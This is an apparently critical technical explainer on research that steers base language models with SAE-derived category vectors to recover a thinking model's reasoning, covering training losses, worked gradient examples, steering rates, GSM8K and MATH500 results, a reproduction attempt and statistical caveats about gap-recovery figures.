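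This flexibility slightly complicates the argument that steering adds too little information to contain the solutions. The network has its own weights and reads the base model's state, so it can use what the base model has computed about the problem to set the steering strength. But it outputs only one number at each position, which scales a fixed direction, so it has very little room to supply the answer to a problem. The calculation still has to come from the base model or from the text already written.

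The categories do not occur equally often. If 9,000 disagreement positions belonged to calculation and 1,000 to checking, a plain average of the loss would give calculation 90% of the weight. Venhoff and colleagues balance the loss across categories. A cross-entropy loss with this balance has the form

loss = (1/C) Σ_c (1/N_c) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | earlier text; steered by α(**h**ᵢ, c) · V_c)

where C is the number of categories, N_c is the number of disagreement positions in category c, the inner sum runs over those positions, and yᵢ is the thinking model's token. In the example, calculation and checking would each get half of the weight, so a single checking position would count nine times as much as a single calculation position.

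The balance matters most for the coefficient network, because all of the categories share it. Without the balance, the network would mainly fit the common categories, whereas each row of V is trained only on positions in its own category. The October 2025 version needed this less because it trained a separate vector for each category and selected the same number of sentences for each.

The training text comes from 9,794 questions, including 5,000 from the training split of MATH. MATH500 is drawn from the test questions, so the vectors are not trained on the problems used to evaluate them, but they are trained on problems of the same kind. Some of the gain on MATH500 in the 2026 version could therefore come from learning habits that suit competition mathematics. In the October 2025 version, the training text came from MMLU-Pro, so a gain on MATH500 also meant that the vectors had carried over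 to a different set of questions.

The researchers trained three times and kept the run that did best on 788 held-out questions. This is better than choosing by benchmark score, which would favour runs that were lucky on the benchmark. But because the results come from the best of three runs, someone who trained only once should expect somewhat worse results on average, especially if runs vary a lot.

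Researchers can also train steering vectors with reinforcement learning, as in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). This method does not require example text from a thinking model.

### One disagreement position, from text to gradient

When solving the problem about Beth's cookies, the thinking model might write "4 × 24 = 96, and 96 / 16 = 6." and then "Wait" as its next token. Given the text before "Wait", the base model predicts "Therefore", so this is a disagreement position. The SAE's top category at this position is Verifying Intermediate Results.

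The toy model from earlier, whose two numbers are the scores of "Therefore" and "Wait", is enough to follow the calculation. Let **h** = (3, 1) again, so that "Wait" starts at 12%. Suppose that partway through training the category vector is V_c = (−0.2, 0.4) and the network outputs α = 0.5. Then:

**h′** = (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−0.2, 0.4) = (2.9, 1.2)

This gives "Wait" a probability of 15%. The loss is −log 0.15, or about 1.87.

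For a softmax followed by cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Here it is

**g** = (0.85, 0.15) − (0, 1) = (0.85, −0.85)

The first score is too high and the second too low. Since the shift is the product of α and V_c, the chain rule gives a gradient for each:

gradient for V_c = α**g** = (0.42, −0.42)

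gradient for α = **g** · V_c = 0.85 × (−0.2) + (−0.85) × 0.4 = −0.51

The optimiser moves V_c and α against the gradient. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than normal in practice, V_c becomes (−0.62, 0.82) and α becomes 1.01. The steered residual stream is now about (2.37, 1.83), the probability of "Wait" is 37%, and the loss has fallen to 1.00.

In a real model, the vector enters at an intermediate layer, so its gradient passes back through all the later layers. A network computes the coefficient α, so the gradient for α continues into that network's weights, which affect α at every other position too. The loss combines many positions, so V_c becomes a compromise that suits its category as a whole, not just this one sentence about cookies.

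The two gradients also show why joint training is delicate. The gradient for V_c is multiplied by α, so when α is close to zero the vector hardly learns. The gradient for α is multiplied by V_c, so when the vector is close to zero the coefficient hardly learns. Nor does the loss settle how to divide the work, because doubling V_c and halving α leaves the shift unchanged. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) analyses the simpler case of one vector and one trainable coefficient. There the change in the shift has three parts:

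change in α**v** = Δα · **v** + α · Δ**v** + Δα · Δ**v**

The last term can make training unstable if both factors change quickly, but if only one changes, the other is barely used. According to the analysis, their learning rates have to be balanced so that when one factor learns faster, the other learns proportionally slower.

The loss at the cookie position only rewards the vector for making "Wait" likely. It doesn't test whether the base model would then redo the division, because the next position again follows the thinking model's text. If the base model can easily do the rest of the check after "Wait", training on the first token is enough. If not, the vector may learn to start checks that the base model cannot finish. The October 2025 loss covered every token in the selected sentence, so it also rewarded a vector for helping with the rest of the check. However, the vector also had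 to fit many tokens that were not decisions.

### What changed between the two versions

| | October 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions behind the training text | MMLU-Pro | 9,794 questions, including 5,000 from the MATH training split |
| Training examples | 2,048 sentences per category that the base model finds unlikely | Positions where the two models predict different next tokens |
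| Tokens in the loss | Every token of the selected sentence | The thinking model's token at each disagreement position |
| What is trained | A bias vector, then one vector per category | All category vectors together with the coefficient network |
| Shared style | Mainly in the bias vector | In the category vectors, with no bias vector |
| Steering coefficient | Chosen from a list of values while the hybrid model writes | Output of the trained network, α(**h**, c) |
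| Balance between categories | Same number of selected sentences for each | Built into the loss |
| Safeguard against overfitting | Early stopping | Best of three runs on 788 held-out questions |

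## How are the vectors applied while the base model writes?

A category vector makes one kind of reasoning step more likely, but it doesn't encode when that step would help. The hybrid model gets the timing from the thinking model, which processes the text as the base model writes it.

### The October 2025 loop

In the October 2025 version, the hybrid model writes each token in four steps:

1. The thinking model reads the question and everything written so far, and the SAE scores its activations for each category.
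2. When the SAE detects a reasoning step, the category with the highest score determines the vector. Otherwise the base model continues without a category vector.
3. The base model predicts the next token several times, with a different coefficient or window each time. The window is the number of preceding tokens that also receive the vector.
4. The thinking model gives each candidate token a probability, and the most probable candidate joins the text.

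For the smaller models, Venhoff and colleagues tried up to ten coefficients and five windows, or up to 50 settings for a single token. For the 32B model, they tried six coefficients.

In the toy model from earlier, the most probable tokens at coefficients of 1, 2 and 10 were "Therefore", "Wait" and "Wait", so the search has only two candidates to compare. If the thinking model gives "Wait" a probability of 60% and "Therefore" 30%, the hybrid writes "Wait". With this search, no single coefficient has to suit every position.

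The last step also keeps the text close to what the thinking model might have written itself. The model's activations are a good guide to the next reasoning step only on such text. But because the thinking model now picks the token as well as the category, the vectors may not account for all of a gain in accuracy.

### The 2026 loop

The 2026 version drops the search and uses disagreement between the models to decide when to steer:

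1. Both models predict the next token from the same text.
2. If the predictions match, that token joins the text without any steering.
3. If they differ, the SAE picks the category *c* with the highest score from the thinking model's activation at that position.
4. The coefficient network computes the strength α from the base model's residual stream and the category.
5. The hybrid adds α · V_c to the residual stream, and the base model writes the token it now predicts.

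At a disagreement position, the steered base model produces the token itself rather than copying the thinking model's, so it may still write its original choice. In the training example about Beth's cookies, one large update to the vector raised the probability of "Wait" to 37%, which leaves "Therefore" at 63%. With that vector, the hybrid would steer at this position and still write "Therefore".

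The test in step 2 also treats all disagreements alike. Suppose the base model gives "Therefore" a probability of 55% and "Wait" 45%, and the thinking model gives the reverse. The hybrid steers, just as it would if each model gave its top token 98%. The coefficient network can compensate by making α small, but it cannot make α negative to reverse a vector. The thinking model affects the strength only through the category, and the network never receives its probabilities, so it has to use the base model's state to estimate how much steering is needed.

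The SAE learned its categories from averages over whole sentences, but during generation the current sentence is unfinished, so the SAE has to classify the activation at a single token. The researchers labelled the training positions in the same way, so each vector has at least learned from the kind of position where the hybrid later uses it. In training, however, the base model processed the thinking model's text, whereas during generation both models process what the hybrid has written, including its mistakes.

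The base model's prompt also changed. In October 2025, it included an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step. The 2026 prompt contains only a request to answer the question, followed by the question and "A:". Venhoff and colleagues chose this minimal prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. The unsteered base model gets the same prompt, which makes its comparison with the hybrid fair. But the thinking models are still told to reason step by step, so part of the gap between base and thinking models may come from the prompt, and steering could be producing some of the gains that a better prompt would have produced.

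### How often steering acts

The table gives the average share of tokens at which the hybrid steers:

| Thinking model | GSM8K, October 2025 | MATH500, October 2025 | GSM8K, 2026 | MATH500, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.8% | 10.7% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5% | 15.8% | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6.5% | 7.8% | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.2% | 9.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
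| QwQ-32B | 12.7% | 12.0% | 28.6% | 22.7% |
| ORZ-0.5B | not tested | not tested | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | not tested | not tested | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | not tested | not tested | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | not tested | not tested | 11.5% | 12.2% |

In the 2026 version, steering is applied at about 5 to 12% of tokens for the RL-trained models and 12 to 24% for the distilled ones. The share is even higher on GSM8K for QwQ-32B, which that version classifies as trained with a mixture of SFT and RL.

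The 2026 hybrid steers wherever the two models predict different next tokens, so these figures also measure how similar the models are. On the hybrid's text, an ORZ model and its base model predict the same next token at roughly 88 to 95% of positions. This makes sense, since RL training starts from the base model's own answers. The October 2025 figures come from a different rule for when to steer, so the rise from 6.5% to 15.0% for the distilled 14B model does not mean more steering was needed.

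The amount of steering can vary widely from problem to problem. For the Llama pair on GSM8K, the 2026 average is 17.6% with a standard deviation of 24.1 percentage points. Since no share can be below zero, the hybrid must have steered lightly on many problems and very heavily on a few. On those few, the models disagreed over long stretches, perhaps because the text had already gone wrong. The ORZ-7B pair varies much less, averaging 6.9% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

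The coefficient α also varies considerably for the distilled 32B model on MATH500, where it averages 5.02 with a standard deviation of 7.57. Average α ranges from 0.25 for the Llama pair on GSM8K to 11.28 for ORZ-32B, but these averages are not comparable between pairs because the steering depends only on the product of α and the vector.

According to the October 2025 abstract, the best hybrid steered only 12% of tokens. At that rate, a 600-token answer would still involve 72 interventions, and each could affect the rest of the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for all later ones.

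Another experiment shows how much a few tokens can do. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used the thinking model Qwen3-8B to help a much smaller base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Wherever the two disagreed strongly, the thinking model wrote a single token, and then the base model took over again. They measured disagreement with a cross-entropy score, summed over every token y in the vocabulary:

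s = −Σ_y p_base(y) log p_thinking(y)

The score is high when the base model assigns high probability to tokens that the thinking model assigns low probability. In the earlier example with "Therefore" and "Wait", it is about 0.7 when both models split their probability almost evenly between the two words, and 3.8 when each assigns 98% to a different word. Unlike the 2026 hybrid's yes-or-no test, the score therefore makes it possible to ignore trivial disagreements.

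When the thinking model wrote about 8% of the tokens, the small base model recovered most of the larger model's reasoning performance and did better than the version of the 0.6B model trained to reason. But the crucial tokens came from a stronger model, so the result does not show that the base model already knew how to reason. A low share of steered tokens is therefore weak evidence of how much the base model contributes. In the central study, the base model has to write the steered tokens itself, which matters more than their share.

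Shen and colleagues also found that the strongest 1% of disagreements in the base model's own answers cluster early, most often about 5% of the way through. By 20%, they are hardly more common than an even spread would produce. The researchers conclude that base models fail mainly at early planning decisions, but their data only partly supports this. A simple classifier labelled 14.1% of the top disagreement tokens as planning, compared with 1.9% of all tokens, so planning is clearly overrepresented but accounts for only about one in seven of the top disagreements.

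### Which vectors the hybrids use

The distilled 14B model and ORZ-32B make very different use of their categories. These are the three most common ones in the 2026 version, with their share of steered positions:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | ORZ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Problem Restatement (65%), Metacognitive Markers (35%), Conditional Reasoning (under 1%) | Numeric Calculation Steps (21%), Performing Calculations (20%), Problem Decomposition (14%) |
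| MATH500 | Problem Restatement (82%), Metacognitive Markers (17%), Numeric Computation (under 1%) | Performing Calculations (37%), Numeric Calculation Steps (12%), Case-by-Case Evaluation (9%) |

The distilled 14B model has five categories, but its hybrid effectively uses two. On MATH500, the Problem Restatement vector is applied at 82% of the steered positions, or more than a tenth of all tokens. The solutions are unlikely to need to restate the question that often. More likely, this feature is active in much of the thinking model's text and gets the highest score by default. If so, its vector was trained on a broad mix of positions and may capture general style more than restatement.

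ORZ-32B spreads its steering more widely. On MATH500, the top three of its fifteen categories cover 58% of steered positions. On each benchmark, the two most common categories concern calculation.

The category names can also be misleading. With QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the hybrid applied the "Speculating answer choices" vector at 17% of steered positions, although GSM8K questions are not multiple choice. The vector may still do something useful there. These statistics count only which vector the hybrid applied, and the base model may have written a different kind of step.

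### A MATH500 problem, step by step

Venhoff and colleagues publish a correct solution by Qwen2.5-32B, steered with ORZ-32B's categories, to a problem that the model gets wrong without steering. The task is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| for real numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that |*ax*² + *bx* + *c*| ≤ 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 17.

The hybrid calls the quadratic *f*(*x*) and evaluates it at both ends and the middle of the interval:

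*f*(0) = *c*

*f*(1) = *a* + *b* + *c*

*f*(1/2) = *a*/4 + *b*/2 + *c*

All three values must lie between −1 and 1. The hybrid then writes that it will finish the problem in Python, followed by a code run and an output that gives the maximum as 1. The hybrid can only write text, so no program ran and the output is made up. It is also wrong, because *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 1 satisfies the condition and gives a larger value, 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

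Next, the hybrid writes that 1 seems too low and returns to the constraints. It tries *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1, finds that all three values are within the limits, and answers 17.

The solution is correct. With these numbers,

*f*(*x*) = 8*x*² − 8*x* + 1 = 8(*x* − 1/2)² − 1

Between 0 and 1, the squared term is never more than 1/4, so *f*(*x*) stays between −1 and 1. To see that no other choice does better, solve the three equations above for the coefficients:

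*a* = 2*f*(0) + 2*f*(1) − 4*f*(1/2)

*b* = −3*f*(0) − *f*(1) + 4*f*(1/2)

*c* = *f*(0)

Each value of *f* is at most 1 in size, so |*a*| ≤ 8, |*b*| ≤ 8 and |*c*| ≤ 1, for a total of at most 17.

The hybrid's solution proves much less than this. It checks three points instead of the whole interval and concludes only that better values do not seem to exist. It also doesn't explain where 8, −8 and 1 come from, though they are the first numbers it tries. The base model may have inferred them from the problem's structure or reproduced them from a similar solution in its pretraining data. Either way, the vectors probably did not supply the numbers.

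Steering acted at about 12% of positions and used vectors from six categories, most often Performing Calculations and Problem Decomposition. ORZ-32B has no checking category, so the self-correction cannot come from a checking vector. The base model may have written it without steering, or a vector from another category may have led to it. The correction is also less impressive than it looks, because the mistake it fixes came from the invented code run.

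### Why the hybrid saves no computation

Running the hybrid takes more compute and memory than running the thinking model alone. In the 2026 version, the thinking model must process every token because the hybrid uses its prediction to detect disagreements between the models. The base model also processes every token, and where the models disagree, it must repeat at least the layers after the vector. For ORZ-32B on MATH500, this takes between 2 and about 2.1 full passes per token, compared with one for the thinking model alone. Both models must also be in memory, and two 32B models take up about 128 GB at two bytes per weight.

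The October 2025 search takes even more computation, with up to 50 predictions by the base model for a single token. In *Reproducibility Report*, Nasvytis (2025) repeated that version's experiment with only the smallest pair of models because computing power was limited. The report describes the loop as computationally demanding and sensitive to the choice of coefficients and windows. On 500 GSM8K problems, the hybrid scored 59.4%, 19 points below the base model's 78.4%. Venhoff and colleagues had reported a drop of 3 points.

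Differences in grading may explain part of this. Nasvytis extracted the final numbers with a script, while the released code uses a language model to judge answers by default. An earlier version of the script rejected correct answers from the hybrid model because of their format. All three models, including the unsteered one, also scored below the published figures. The failed reproduction is therefore only weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that the October 2025 loop is hard to get working from the published description and code.

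The extra computation matters little for the study's purpose, which is to find out what the extra training teaches. In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues try to rebuild the difference between a base model and its thinking counterpart from parts that people can interpret, an approach they call constructive model diffing. One of those parts is the timing, so the thinking model has to be present. The researchers suggest that their results point to more efficient ways of drawing out a base model's reasoning, but a method that saved computation would have to work without the thinking model while the base model writes.

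## How much accuracy is gained on GSM8K and MATH500, and at which model sizes?

The gains differ greatly between the two versions of the central study. In the October 2025 version, steering raised MATH500 accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points in base models with 14 and 32 billion weights, but by only about two points in the smaller ones. In the 2026 version, steered base models recovered at most about a third of the accuracy gap to distilled models, but 49% to 107% of the gap to RL-trained models, even when the base model had only half a billion weights.

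### The October 2025 results

The figures here come from the 22 October 2025 revision of the paper, which Venhoff and colleagues first posted on 8 October. They tested five pairs of models on 500 problems from each benchmark, so one problem is worth 0.2 points. The numbers in parentheses are the hybrid's change from the base model.

**GSM8K, October 2025 version**

| Thinking model | Base model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
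|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 83.8% | 80.8% (−3.0) | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 63.4% (+25.6) | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 90.8% | 93.0% (+2.2) | 94.2% | 64.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.6% | 94.4% (+1.8) | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.6% | 94.8% (+2.2) | 96.4% | 57.9% |

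On GSM8K, the larger base models had very little room to improve. Qwen2.5-32B solved 463 of the 500 problems without steering, the hybrid solved 472, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 474. The hybrid therefore recovered nine problems of an 11-problem gap, or 81.8%, the highest recovery on this benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B started much lower and solved 128 more problems with steering. This is by far the most convincing GSM8K result, even though its 56.1% recovery is the lowest positive one in the table.

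**MATH500, October 2025 version**

| Thinking model | Base model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% (+2.2) | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% (+1.8) | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% (+16.8) | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% (+15.2) | 86.0% | 57.1% |
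| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% (+21.0) | 86.4% | 91.3% |

MATH500 leaves more room for improvement than GSM8K. The three largest model pairs gained between 76 and 105 problems. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about three percentage points, or 15 problems, so these gains are well beyond chance. The two smaller pairs gained 11 and nine problems, which chance could easily produce.

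With the same vectors, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.6 points on GSM8K but only 1.8 on MATH500. Perhaps the model can do grade-school arithmetic when steered to work through the steps, but can't do enough of the algebra in competition problems for the steps to help. This would fit the idea that steering vectors only bring out what a model can already do. However, the vectors or their coefficients may also have been poorly suited to the harder problems.

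### The 2026 results

The 2026 version covers nine pairs: the five from October 2025 and four from the ORZ series.

| Thinking models | Training | Gap recovered, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | Near or below zero |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | About 12 to 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Mixture of SFT and RL | 14.3% on MATH500 |
| ORZ-0.5B, ORZ-1.5B, ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B | RL | 49 to 107% |

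A recovery below zero means that steering made the base model less accurate. A recovery above 100% means that the hybrid was more accurate than the thinking model, though the difference may be only a few problems. If the gap between the base and thinking models is 30 points, for example, a recovery of 107% puts the hybrid about two points ahead. That is about ten problems out of 500, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

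On GSM8K, the vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 69.4% to 78.4%, a useful gain, though most of the gap to the distilled model remained. Venhoff and colleagues write in the lay summary of the 2026 version that the method failed for models trained to imitate a larger one. This is fair for the two smaller distilled models but too strong for the larger ones.

### Do larger models gain more?

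In the October 2025 version, Venhoff and colleagues observed that smaller models gained less and suggested that the steering directions in these models may be less clean. But the five model pairs also differ in ways other than size, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of size. The 8B model is a Llama model, while the 1.5B model is Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's specialisation in mathematics matters a lot. Without steering, the model scored 66.2% on MATH500, higher than the much larger general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B (58.6%) and Qwen2.5-32B (59.4%). The larger models probably had mathematical ability that the prompt alone did not bring out, so steering had more to add. Among the October 2025 pairs, only the two that match Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B with their distilled versions differ mainly in size. Their recoveries on MATH500 were almost the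 same, at 60.4% and 57.1%.

The ORZ series is a better test of the effect of size because all four models started from Qwen2.5 base models and had the same kind of training. Every pair, including the smallest, recovered at least 49% of its gap. A small base model can therefore respond well to steering, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the 1.5B and 8B distilled pairs did so badly in 2026.

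A small hybrid can recover most of the accuracy gap between its base and thinking models and still get many problems wrong. Recovery in the ORZ-0.5B pair, for example, is measured against ORZ-0.5B's own accuracy.

### How two recoveries fell to about 14%

Two of the most impressive results from October 2025 shrank in the 2026 version:

| Thinking model, on MATH500 | Gap recovered, October 2025 | Gap recovered, 2026 |
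|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% | 14.3% |

The vectors added fewer points in 2026 than in October 2025, as well as recovering a smaller percentage of the gap. The bare 2026 prompt may well have reduced the percentage by lowering the base score and so widening the gap, but this can't be the whole explanation. No gap can exceed 100 points, so a recovery of 14.8% is a gain of at most 14.8 points, compared with 15.2 in October 2025. For QwQ-32B, the maximum is 14.3 points, compared with 21.0. A more realistic gap of 50 points would put both gains at a little over seven points.

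At least four things changed between the versions:

- **The vectors and how the hybrid uses them.** The vectors come from a new training procedure, and the thinking model no longer chooses among several steered tokens, a step that had probably helped the older hybrids.
- **The prompt.** The base model no longer receives an instruction to reason step by step.
- **The grader.** In the 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the answers. The code released with the October 2025 version uses GPT-4.1 by default, according to Nasvytis.
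- **The token limit.** In the 2026 version, answers can be at most 2,048 tokens long.

The choice of grader can substantially change the measured accuracy. In trying to reproduce the smallest GSM8K result, Nasvytis graded the same answers with two scripts, the second of which recognised more answer formats. With the second script, the base model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 78.4% and the hybrid's from 51.8% to 59.4%, so the hybrid's deficit grew from 14.6 to 19.0 points. Language-model judges are probably less sensitive to format than scripts, but two judges may still disagree about an unfinished or ambiguous answer.

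The token limit could also have hurt some hybrids. In October 2025, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-14B and its distilled model averaged 1,446 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 1,637 on the easier GSM8K, so some answers probably ran past the 2,048-token limit. The other hybrids averaged about 760 to 1,040 tokens on MATH500, so the limit should have affected them less.

The published experiments do not vary these factors one at a time, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The ablations in the October 2025 version test some parts of that method separately, but they do not connect it to the 2026 method.

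The evidence for the paper's claim about RL also changed. In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues described QwQ-32B as trained with RL, and its 91% recovery was their best evidence that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. By 2026 they classified it as trained with a mixture of methods, and its recovery on MATH500 was 14.3%. The evidence now comes from the ORZ models, which were not in the earlier version. They suit the question better because they were trained without SFT, but they do not confirm the earlier result.

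### A step-by-step prompt and a steering vector

The GSM8K scores of Qwen2.5-32B show how much the prompt may matter. The hybrids in this comparison use vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Prompt and version | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction, October 2025 | 92.6% | 94.4% | 1.8 points |
| Question and "A:" only, 2026 | 69.4% | 78.4% | 9.0 points |

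Without steering, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 23.2 points higher on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt than with the bare prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, it also scored 14.2 points higher than the 2026 hybrid, which needed a second 32B model running alongside it. The base model could therefore already solve most of the problems it got wrong with the bare prompt, which supports the hypothesis that pretraining supplies the skills.

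It also makes the 2026 gain harder to interpret. The vectors may work partly by making the model write out its steps, which one sentence in the prompt could also do. This concern applies to the RL-trained pairs too. The example sentence for ORZ-32B's Problem Decomposition category is "Let's break down the problem step by step", so a vector trained on such positions may have much the same effect as the old instruction.

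The grader and the token limit changed along with the prompt, and these changes could account for some of the 23.2-point difference, though probably not most of it. Some of the difference may also come from the prompt being so short that the base model might give only a number after "A:", as many question-and-answer pages do.

In October 2025 tests, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500 by 15.2 points with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the thinking model and by 21.0 points with QwQ-32B. The base model received the step-by-step instruction both with and without steering, so the gains must come from something other than the instruction, possibly including the thinking model's choice among candidate tokens.

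Running the 2026 hybrids and their base models with both prompts, using the same grader and token limit, would separate the effect of the vectors from that of the prompt. MATH500 would be the better benchmark because, on GSM8K, the step-by-step prompt brought Qwen2.5-32B to within 2.2 points of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in October 2025, a gap too small to measure what the vectors add.

### When the gap recovered misleads

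The same GSM8K scores show that the percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading. In October 2025, a gain of 1.8 points was a recovery of 81.8%. The 2026 gain was five times as large, but the recovery was only about 30% because the gap between the base and thinking models was much wider. (The thinking model can't score above 100%, so the gap was at most 30.6 points and the recovery at least 29%.)

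When the gap is small, a few problems can also change the percentage a lot. In the October 2025 results, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B solved 11 more problems than the base model, and the hybrid solved nine more. The hybrid would have recovered 64% of the gap if it had solved two fewer problems, and 100% if it had solved two more. The gap is about one and a half standard errors from zero, so another sample of GSM8K problems might have shown no gap.

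The formula breaks down when the thinking model does worse than its base. This happened on GSM8K with the 1.5B pair in October 2025, where the base model scored 83.8% and both the thinking model and the hybrid scored 80.8%. The formula gives

(80.8 − 83.8) / (80.8 − 83.8) = 100%

although steering cost the model three points. Venhoff and colleagues list the recovery as 0.0%, which is more sensible but is not what the formula gives. They also list 0.0% for some hybrids that fell below their base model when they tried fewer steering settings. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, for instance, the score fell by 5.4 points, and the formula gives −10.4%. An average of such entries would hide the harm.

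The replication produced an even stranger figure. With the more tolerant script, the thinking model scored 70.2%, which is 8.2 points below the base model, while the hybrid was 19.0 points below it. The formula divides one deficit by the other and gives a recovery of 232% for a hybrid that did far worse than either model. This pair was also a poor test of the study's main claim, because the published hybrid had not beaten its base model in the first place. Even a perfect replication would have found no gain. (An unfinished draft by Nasvytis, also from December 2025, covered only 10 problems, too few to say anything about accuracy.)

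The base score can also vary for no stated reason. In the October 2025 results for MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B scores 59.4% when paired with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63.4% when paired with QwQ-32B. The model, the benchmark and the prompt format are the same, and the base model runs without steering, so the thinking model should make no difference. Swapping the two base scores has these effects:

| Thinking model | Gap recovered, as published | Gap recovered with the other base score |
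|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The first figure changes by almost eight percentage points, while the second hardly changes because that hybrid is so close to its thinking model. Neither change undermines the conclusion that steering helped in October 2025. But if the base score can vary by four points between runs, a two-point gain for a smaller model is weak evidence that steering helped it.

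The error bars in the 2026 version do not settle such questions, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. For the GSM8K gain from 69.4% to 78.4%, this uncertainty is considerable. Assuming 500 problems, as in October 2025, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 500 + 0.784 × 0.216 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. A 95% interval for the gain then runs from about 3.6 to 14.4 points. The two systems answered the same problems, which usually makes the true interval narrower. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points, and so is any recovery calculated from it.

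The 91% recovery figure from October 2025 is similarly uncertain. The 21-point gain is much too large to be chance, but the remaining two-point gap between the hybrid and QwQ-32B could easily be zero or six points, so the recovery could be anywhere from about 70% to slightly over 100%.

### The 11% average for distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues report in their 2026 abstract that hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and only 11% for distilled ones. The 11% doesn't quite match their results, which average about 8.5% across the four distilled pairs and that version's three benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500. Adding QwQ-32B raises the average to about 10.7%, so the published figure seems to include that model, even though the abstract counts it separately as mixed.

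The two averages also imply a value of about 19.5% for QwQ-32B over the three benchmarks, since five pairs at 10.7% total 53.5 and four pairs at 8.5% total 34. QwQ-32B's value is higher than that of the average distilled pair but far below those of the RL-trained pairs.

Another ICML abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counts five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, which means that it places QwQ-32B in the RL group. If the 76% is a plain average over the four ORZ pairs, adding QwQ-32B would lower it to about 65%:

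(4 × 76 + 19.5) / 5 ≈ 65

The final classification may well better describe how the developers trained QwQ-32B, and it also sharpens the contrast between the two groups. The contrast with 8.5% is large whether the other figure is 76% or 65%, so the mislabelled average affects the abstract's accuracy more than its conclusion.

Another weakness of averaging percentages is that every pair gets the same weight, however large its gap. In the October 2025 results for MATH500, the five recoveries average 46%, but dividing the total gain (57.0 points) by the total gap (141.8 points) gives 40%. The second figure is lower because the Llama pair has by far the widest gap and recovered almost none of it. Neither method is wrong, but when the gaps vary this much, the points gained should appear next to the average.

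### Are the thinking models' own scores right?

Every recovery figure also depends on the thinking model's score. If that score is too low, perhaps because the token limit cuts the model off before it answers, the gap between the base and thinking models will look too small, which makes a positive recovery look too large.

The October 2025 scores look low. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists MATH500 scores 5.3 to 9.3 points higher for the same four distilled models. The last column below shows what the gap recovered would be with those scores.

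| Distilled model | MATH500, October 2025 version | MATH500, Qwen3 report | Gap recovered, as published | Gap recovered, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.6% | 83.9% | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 89.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 86.4% | 93.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 86.0% | 94.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% |

This check is rough because it mixes scores from different test conditions. If the Qwen3 report's conditions were more favorable, they might have raised the hybrid scores too. Still, the 14B and 32B hybrids may have recovered somewhat less than half of the gap to their thinking models' full performance, instead of nearly 60%.

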